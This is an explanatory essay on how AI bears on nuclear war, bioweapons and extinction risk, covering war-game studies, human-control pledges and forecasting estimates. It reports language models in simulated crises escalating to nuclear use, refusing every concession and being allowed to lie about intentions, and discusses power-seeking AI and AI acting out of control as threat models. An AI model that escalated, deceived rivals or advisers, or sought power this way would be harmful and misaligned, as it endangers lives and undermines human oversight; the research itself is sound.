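AI might help with arms control too. Software can search far more satellite images than human analysts, which is useful now that New START's inspections have ended. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside. Some participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops suggested that a future AI could run an arms-control regime by itself, monitoring the parties and ruling on violations. Rivals would then have to trust the same machine, which might be harder than trusting inspectors.

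The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with less risky uses of AI and requiring new tests and approval before anyone moves a tool to a more sensitive use. Otherwise, software that a ministry bought to sort images could end up helping to choose targets without anyone deciding that it should.

In 2025 Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND considered whether AI might start a major war of any kind, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They examined six routes:

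- AI shifts the balance of power, so a state sees an opportunity for aggression.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- War costs fewer lives and less money, so leaders are readier to start one.
- Economic upheaval at home leads a government to seek a conflict abroad.
- An AI system takes military action by accident or out of control.
- Software gives leaders wrong or very aggressive advice.

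They concluded that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis, nuclear weapons make them cautious, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection. This is a good argument against treating war as the natural result of better AI, but it is less reassuring about nuclear war, because faster decisions and submarines that are easier to find would weaken some of the protections it relies on. The conclusion is also compatible with the annual risk rising from 1% to 1.5%.

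### Language models in nuclear war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published one of the first studies of language models as war leaders. Each of the five models they tested played all eight governments in a world of invented countries. Most escalated. Some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated war between the United States and China, though the simulation offered no nuclear options.

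In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Each model played 14 of the 42 sides, and the table shows the share of those 14 in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
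|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

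*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) quotes Payne as saying that tactical weapons were used in 95% of games. A game counts toward that figure if either side used one at any point, so it is not the share of decisions in which the models chose nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much lower rates in August 2026. They gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 written scenarios, about half of which were crises involving a nuclear power. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In those crises, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. When nuclear threats were also counted, the rate ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

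Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than individual choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 47% of games. The rest may come from the studies' designs. Payne's games had winners and losers, and many had deadlines, whereas Jensen's team asked for a single recommendation.

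The advice in the second study was also inconsistent. The models were asked each crisis question five times, and they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The team points out that this difference is not necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. For three models, adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by four to eight percentage points.

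Real commanders might not get the same results. A model in a game has nothing to lose, and it may follow the conventions of the war stories and strategy books in its training data. The games also leave out the allies, officers and advisers who would argue with a president. Jensen's team had no human answers for comparison. In a sample of crisis questions where the team let models reject all the listed options, they did so 19% of the time. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that Payne's study had not been peer-reviewed. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

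Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already help human strategists with their decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also predicts that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. When models are used as advisers, their inconsistent answers are more worrying than the dramatic endings of the simulated wars. A model that recommends a nuclear threat on Monday and talks on Tuesday, given the same facts, is no help in a crisis, and an official who asks only once will not notice the inconsistency.

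### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by their two countries. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. The difference matters because a president could keep full control of the final order while relying on software for everything he knows about the attack.

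The US defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. Reuters reported that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised some form of human control.

According to AI Frontiers, these promises are easy to make because no leader would want to break them. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially unwilling to share power. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products found none for nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence of what China's military buys, though the requests studied might not include its most secret projects.

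According to Long, a ruler who fears that a surprise attack will kill him, but doesn't trust his generals or want to name a successor, might prefer to leave retaliation to a machine. The Soviet Union had this problem when it built Perimeter. North Korea has it now, and a 2022 law there provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. The law does not mention AI and may be mostly a threat, but it shows that self-confident rulers don't always keep the decision to themselves.

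The promises are also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but no government will let a rival examine the software in its command bunkers, and an update could change that software overnight. The Federation suggests that AI companies set their own limits, such as refusing to let anyone use their models for launch authority. A company can enforce this only if it knows how its customers are using its models. The Federation cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, over safeguards on military use, as an example of what happens when a company and its customer disagree.

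### Help for makers of biological weapons

AI could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe with pathogens. If one capable person in a million is willing to kill everyone, the chance that at least one such person exists is about 1% among 10,000 capable people and about 10% among 100,000.

The best experiment so far did not find that AI helped beginners with laboratory work. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biological work, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were nearly equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the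 success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

In their 2026 reports, developers express more concern, mainly about other users. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In February, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex placed the model in the company's "High" category for biology, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI has used this label as a precaution, without definitive proof that a model can provide such help.

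These findings can all be true, because a novice may fail through poor technique or a contaminated sample, which a chatbot cannot fix, while a trained team with a good laboratory may benefit from expert answers. AI might have made up for some of the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but not for its haste or its leader's moods. The companies are also assessing their own products, and outsiders can't fully check their conclusions.

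Specialised AI tools for biology add to the risk from chatbots. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed more than 1,100 of these tools from 76 countries, examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Many of the riskiest are open source, so no company can withdraw them from a suspicious user. Governments would therefore have to rely more on checks outside the software, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In another study, RAND recommends larger stocks of respirators and air cleaners, along with a detection system that isn't limited to pathogens chosen in advance. These defences would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

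### A war to stop a rival's AI

AI might also provoke a nuclear war before anyone has built superintelligence. If China and the United States both believe that the first country to develop it will permanently dominate the other, the country that is behind has a reason to attack while it still can. The country that is ahead may promise not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards. An attack on its data centres could lead to retaliation and eventually to nuclear war.

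AI Frontiers explains why the AI race could be more frightening than earlier arms races. Before the First World War, Germany launched 59% as many large warships as Britain but could still threaten the Royal Navy. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. Leaders appear to think of AI differently, as a contest in which second place could mean losing everything. They also can't count a rival's AI capabilities as they count ships, which leaves room for exaggeration. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles.

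But fear of falling behind would not be enough to justify a nuclear war. A leader who attacks has to believe that the rival will succeed, that success will bring permanent domination, and that an attack will prevent it. If each belief has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the war prevents domination in one case out of eight. Attacking would then make sense only if the war were less than an eighth as bad as domination. Few leaders would believe that about a war that destroyed their own cities.

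History mostly supports the sceptics. Some Americans called for a preventive war while the United States was the only country with the bomb, but President Harry Truman rejected the idea. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. In another background paper for the Federation's meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out that AI may never have its "Hiroshima moment". If progress is gradual and nobody can tell when a rival has gained a decisive capability, there is no obvious deadline for attacking.

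Sabotage is more tempting because it takes fewer resources. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would disable any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner control, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They hoped this threat would deter everyone from racing. But states could misjudge any of these operations. If each had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, twenty would have a 33% chance between them. The threat is also less useful if a state can copy its best model to hidden computers, and a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to do so.

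## How likely each is judged to be

Humans have never gone extinct, so the chance of it can't be calculated from past cases. Most published figures are people's own estimates, and a few come from models that multiply several such estimates together. The figures are usually much higher for extinction from AI than from nuclear war, but they differ from one another by factors of thousands or more, so it matters how people arrived at them.

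### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. They made forecasts first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

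Nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who best predicted the others' answers earned the most. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's companion article on AI. The last column is the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure, which is roughly how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

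| Danger | Group | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On these figures, about one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants rated AI highest for extinction because a machine could deliberately hunt down survivors. But some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little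 reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

The ratios are only rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three people put catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 10%, and extinction at 0.5%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 2.5%, but their individual ratios are 50%, 0.25% and 1%, which have a median of 1%.

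The experts' ratios are harder to compare than the superforecasters' because different experts assessed each danger. The 13 nuclear specialists are a small sample, and some AI specialists may have entered the field because they were already worried. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where extinction from AI is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

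The individual estimates behind the medians also varied enormously. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The institute found that much of the disagreement about extinction from nuclear weapons was about nuclear winter.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. People who rarely deal with tiny probabilities may think of 1% as the smallest sensible answer. One of the institute's staff thought this had affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the tournament did not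 test that, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the figures a great deal.

The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody could check the long-range answers for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

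Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, gave a simpler explanation. He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, but noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that 59 questions were too many for anyone to argue properly about the important ones. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI looked like the hype of earlier decades.

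### How the AI forecasts have fared

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

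| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favour the experts, but less strongly than four independent successes would, because all four stem from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models.

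They also provide little direct evidence about extinction. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparably large effect, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AGI exists, and a superforecaster who now accepts that it is coming soon could still think extinction very unlikely.

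Answers about timing also depended heavily on definitions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AGI, as defined in the follow-up survey, would exist by 2070.

Short-range accuracy has so far not shown whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust, although the institute had hoped it would. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and disease, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, for example. Accuracy had no clear relationship to how likely people thought extinction was. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. That rule does well when most of the questions are about rare events or slow trends,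 but it could not predict the first catastrophe of a new kind.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other people's answers, points towards lower risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that group had only five people. The superforecasters who scored well may also have done so partly because they know one another and have often discussed these subjects.

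### The later nuclear survey

The institute studied nuclear weapons again in 2024, with Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

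This is much better evidence of what specialists think about nuclear war, because it comes from over a hundred experts instead of 13. The experts considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, by a small margin. The median participant thought that fighting between the two would triple the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

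The survey also gives reason to doubt the tournament's figures. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, which is hundreds of millions of people, by 2050. In 2024 a group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, even though any war that passed the first threshold would easily pass the second. The participants were not all the same, and the earlier deadline would explain only part of the gap. People may be judging how dangerous nuclear weapons feel in general, without adjusting much for the number of deaths.

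Older surveys gave higher figures. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security and non-proliferation experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack took place, which is weak evidence against that estimate, because it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are probably the most widely quoted. They cover the century from 2020 and count any existential catastrophe, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so they should be higher than figures for extinction alone. Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from AI whose goals conflict with human ones at 1 in 10. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

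| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |

Ord and the superforecasters give similar estimates for nuclear war but very different ones for pandemics. Adding the first two rows gives a rough figure for self-destruction by weapons. Both rate the risk from AI as higher than this, by a factor of about three for Ord and between four and five for the superforecasters. But nearly all of Ord's total for weapons comes from pathogens, while nearly 90% of the superforecasters' comes from nuclear bombs.

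Ord explained his figure for AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He put the chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity would come through it safely at about 80%, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. In a report on the subject, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used more steps to estimate the risk by 2070. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some of them seeking power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplying these gives about 14%. Two further steps, from damage to a permanent loss of human control and from there to existential catastrophe, lower his estimate to 5%.

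Splitting an estimate into steps lets readers see where they disagree, but it can also mislead. Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six steps 90% would get 53% overall, and someone who gave each 50% would get 1.6%, though neither would find any single step very surprising. People can also easily forget that each figure is supposed to assume the earlier steps have already happened.

In a 2024 essay, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and that nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He described some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others that lowered them. He did not update his earlier figures. New START, one of the protections he was worried about, has expired since the essay came out.

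### One in 169 billion

In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has worked as a contractor for ALLFED, published a far lower estimate of the nuclear risk. He calculated that the annual chance of a nuclear war causing human extinction between 2025 and 2050 is 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 169 billion. The superforecasters' median for the risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 1.6 million times as high.

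Grilo combined two estimates. He based the lower one, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, on combatant deaths in past wars. Larger wars are rarer, and he extended that pattern to a war that killed everyone. The higher estimate, 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the product of three probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% | A forecast of 29% before 2050 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site |
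| The world then produces too little food for everyone, even if people share it equally | 4.22% | A simulation of possible wars, with varying numbers of weapons, targets and amounts of soot |
| Humanity then dies out | 0.0001% | The typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years |

The first two steps are ordinary forecasts, but the third is the main reason the estimates are so low. A species that lasts a million years has, on average, about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any given year, but nearly all those years are normal, while the third step concerns the years after a war has destroyed much of the world's food supply. Grilo checked his figure against Luke Oman's guess of between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. He thought the two were compatible because his own threshold for insufficient food was lower,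 at about 84 Tg. Using the top of Oman's range would make the higher estimate a hundred times larger, at 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

The estimate from past wars has a different weakness, in that its data include nothing close to extinction. The deadliest of those wars, the Second World War, killed about 3% of humanity. None of them could have produced enough soot to darken the sky. Though the pattern in soldiers' deaths may be very useful for estimating how often wars grow large, it may be of little use for predicting how soot would affect harvests.

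Grilo then took the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product and lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic mean would be 2.77 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 47 times higher. The geometric mean is also more sensitive to the lower estimate. If that estimate were a million times lower, the geometric mean would fall by a factor of a thousand, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

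Someone who thinks each estimate has a 50% chance of being right should use the arithmetic mean. The lower estimate is almost zero, so the overall chance is about half the higher estimate of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that similar methods have often done well at combining many people's forecasts. But tests of those methods mostly involved events that happen fairly often, and they provide little evidence about combining two models whose answers differ by a factor of nearly 9,000.

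Neither correcting the mean nor using Oman's highest figure would bring Grilo's estimate close to the superforecasters'. Oman's figure, with the other steps unchanged, gives about 0.0004% for the rest of the century, less than a hundredth of their median. Many tournament participants wrote that some people would survive almost any nuclear war on islands, in caves or in the far south. That view is hard to reconcile with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 killing nearly everyone. Grilo is probably right that the tournament's figure is too high for direct extinction. He also argued that indirect effects would add little, because his figures from past wars include disease and hunger and he expected civilisation to recover. This second argument depends on much less certain evidence about recovery and later politics.

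### When the model may be wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability and still be based on a mistake. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and very high stakes. Their point is that the chance of a disaster has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(extinction if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

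When the first part is extremely small, the second can easily be larger. Suppose someone thinks Grilo's calculation is probably right, but sees a 10% chance that it contains an error and that the true yearly risk is more than 0.001%. Their overall estimate must then be above 0.1 × 0.001% = 0.0001% a year, which is about 170,000 times Grilo's figure.

Anyone who accepts Grilo's overall estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² must put the probability that the yearly risk exceeds 0.001% below about 1 in 1.7 million. The superforecasters' median implies an average yearly risk just below that level. Accepting Grilo's estimate therefore means being almost completely certain that a large share of them were wrong, on a question where the best climate models are still in dispute.

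Grilo anticipated part of this objection and replied that unknown factors might make the true risk lower as well as higher, that they also affect other dangers, and that estimates of extreme risks have tended to fall as people study them. The history of nuclear fears gives the last point some support. But his estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² can't be too high by more than that amount, whereas if the true risk is 0.001%, it is too low by more than a million times as much.

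The objection also has limits. Its lower bound depends entirely on the credence one starts with, and a person could produce an alarming figure for almost anything by assuming a 10% chance of being badly wrong. That assumption needs a reason. In the nuclear case there are several, including Grilo's doubtful third step, the untested models of soot, and the harms that researchers have only recently begun to study. These justify putting the chance of being badly wrong well above one in a million, though it might be nearer 1% than 10%.

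Doubt about models also affects the comparison with AI. Grilo guessed that the yearly risk of extinction from AI was 0.001%, or 1.7 million times his nuclear figure. If a 10% doubt about the nuclear model raises that figure to at least 0.0001%, the AI risk is at most ten times the nuclear risk, unless similar doubts raise the AI figure too. Doubt may lower larger estimates, such as Ord's 10%, because the argument for a high risk may be wrong. Model uncertainty therefore tends to narrow the gap between the two risks without reversing their order.

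### What near misses can show

People who think nuclear war is likely often point to near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov reported in 1983. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, tournament participants with higher forecasts tended to give these events more weight. Others started from the long period without nuclear war. The most common answer to how often a nuclear catastrophe had happened was "never", but participants disagreed about how to base a forecast on that.

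One method of estimating the risk is the rule of three. If something has not happened in n years, and its yearly chance has stayed the same, that chance is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. The record therefore rules out a yearly risk of 10% but is consistent with any risk from almost zero to 3%.

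Near misses could in principle narrow that range. Analysts would multiply how often near misses happen by the chance that each one leads to war. They can count the known cases, though others are probably still secret and people disagree about which ones qualify. The chance of war is much harder to estimate. Suppose there have been 20 near misses. If each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 18%. If each had a 10% chance, it was 88%. The peaceful end of all 20 doesn't rule out either figure, because by the same reasoning as the rule of three it is consistent with a chance of up to about 14% each.

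Even people who took part in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how likely war had been. President John F. Kennedy reportedly said that during the crisis he had put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had attended the same meetings and read the same intelligence, later suggested that the risk had been about one in a hundred, though he was judging the risk of nuclear war specifically.

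Near misses are also ambiguous. The 1983 alarm shows that a warning system could fail badly, but also that an officer could recognise the mistake. The same list may include an incident in which one safeguard out of five failed and a much more alarming one in which four failed. Near misses are most useful as evidence of particular faults that engineers and governments can correct. They are poor evidence of the overall risk and provide almost no evidence about extinction, since none of them shows what would have happened to the survivors of a war.

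The risk of extinction is also harder to judge from history than the risk of ordinary accidents. An airline can compare its near misses with its crashes, but nobody would survive to look back on a nuclear war that killed everyone. People will therefore always find a record without such a war, whatever the risk was. This matters less for wars that leave survivors, which the evidence suggests would be nearly all nuclear wars.

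### Methods for analysing nuclear risk

Governments use probabilities of this kind even when they distrust them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. The warning apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to deter Russia. Russian troops withdrew from the city that November without being surrounded, so nobody can tell whether 50% was a good estimate.

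According to the same study, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. To find out why such estimates vary so much, the Carnegie researchers held three workshops in 2024 at which 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts estimated how invented crises would escalate. Their numerical estimates were still extremely uncertain. The researchers concluded that the uncertainty came mainly from real disagreement about how wars escalate, such as whether leaders could keep control after the first nuclear weapon was used. They also concluded that forecasting was useful for revealing such disagreements.

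The National Academies reached a similar view in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study requested by Congress. The committee examined methods and did not estimate the chance of war. It noted that relevant data are scarce and that opponents are hard to predict because they change their plans in response to one another. A rival government may, for example, notice a new defence and look for a way round it. The committee wanted analysts to state their assumptions and uncertainties clearly and to be cautious about relying on any single method. It thought structured analysis could inform decisions but not replace judgement.

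Comparing remedies is often easier than estimating the total risk. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, while the median superforecaster said 15%. The two groups disagreed much more about the size of the risk, with medians that differed by a factor of five.

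## Whether extinction is far worse than near-extinction

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI was more likely to cause extinction. Which danger ranks higher therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose most people. The table shows the expected deaths from each danger, based on their forecasts and the assumption that a catastrophe with survivors kills two billion people. Each death in an extinction is counted once, ten times or a thousand times.

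| Weight on a death in an extinction | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 million | 66 million |
| 10 | 139 million | 347 million |
| 1,000 | 6.1 billion | 31 billion |

Nuclear weapons rank first if extinction is only as bad as its death toll, but AI overtakes them once extinction is treated as about 1.7 times as bad as that.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

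His reason is that civilisation could have a very long future. It began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have taken less than a second. A war would end this history if it killed everyone, but might only interrupt it if some people survived.

Parfit expected two groups who agree on little else to support the view that extinction is far worse than near-extinction. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would object to the loss of all future happy lives. People who care little about the sum of happiness and more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world would also find extinction extremely bad, because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

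Today the 99% war would leave about 82 million people alive, and Parfit's claim depends on whether they could recover. If they have a chance p of rebuilding a civilisation with a long future, and failing to rebuild would lose that future, then the war destroys a share 1 − p of the future's expected value and killing the survivors destroys the remaining p. If the future matters far more than the present, killing the survivors is the greater loss only if p is above one half, and very much greater only if p is close to one. Rodriguez's headline odds of recovery, 97% or more, would support Parfit's claim, but her worst case of 32% would not.

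Estimates of the loss differ enormously. Rendall mentions one that the war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse", measured by the people who would never live. He also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive, so the figure includes almost nothing for future people.

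### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about what most people think. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe", left the cause of the deaths open, and lowered the death toll of the lesser disaster from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%.

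The researchers randomly gave each of 1,251 British and 855 American participants one of five versions. Besides the basic version, there was one about zebras and one in which the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. Another reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a utopian version promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse.

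| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right, at least for people who had not already taken up the cause. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilisation versions support the point about victims, though the increase among Americans in the sterilisation version was small enough to be due to chance.

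The basic version did not say whether the survivors would recover, while the long-term reminder said that they could. Some participants may therefore have imagined a world that never recovered, in which case they did not necessarily disagree with Parfit. Responses to the utopian version show that many people accept his conclusion when told that the future will be wonderful, but not that they expect such a future. In a separate study by the same team, 183 Americans on average expected the future to be about as good as the present.

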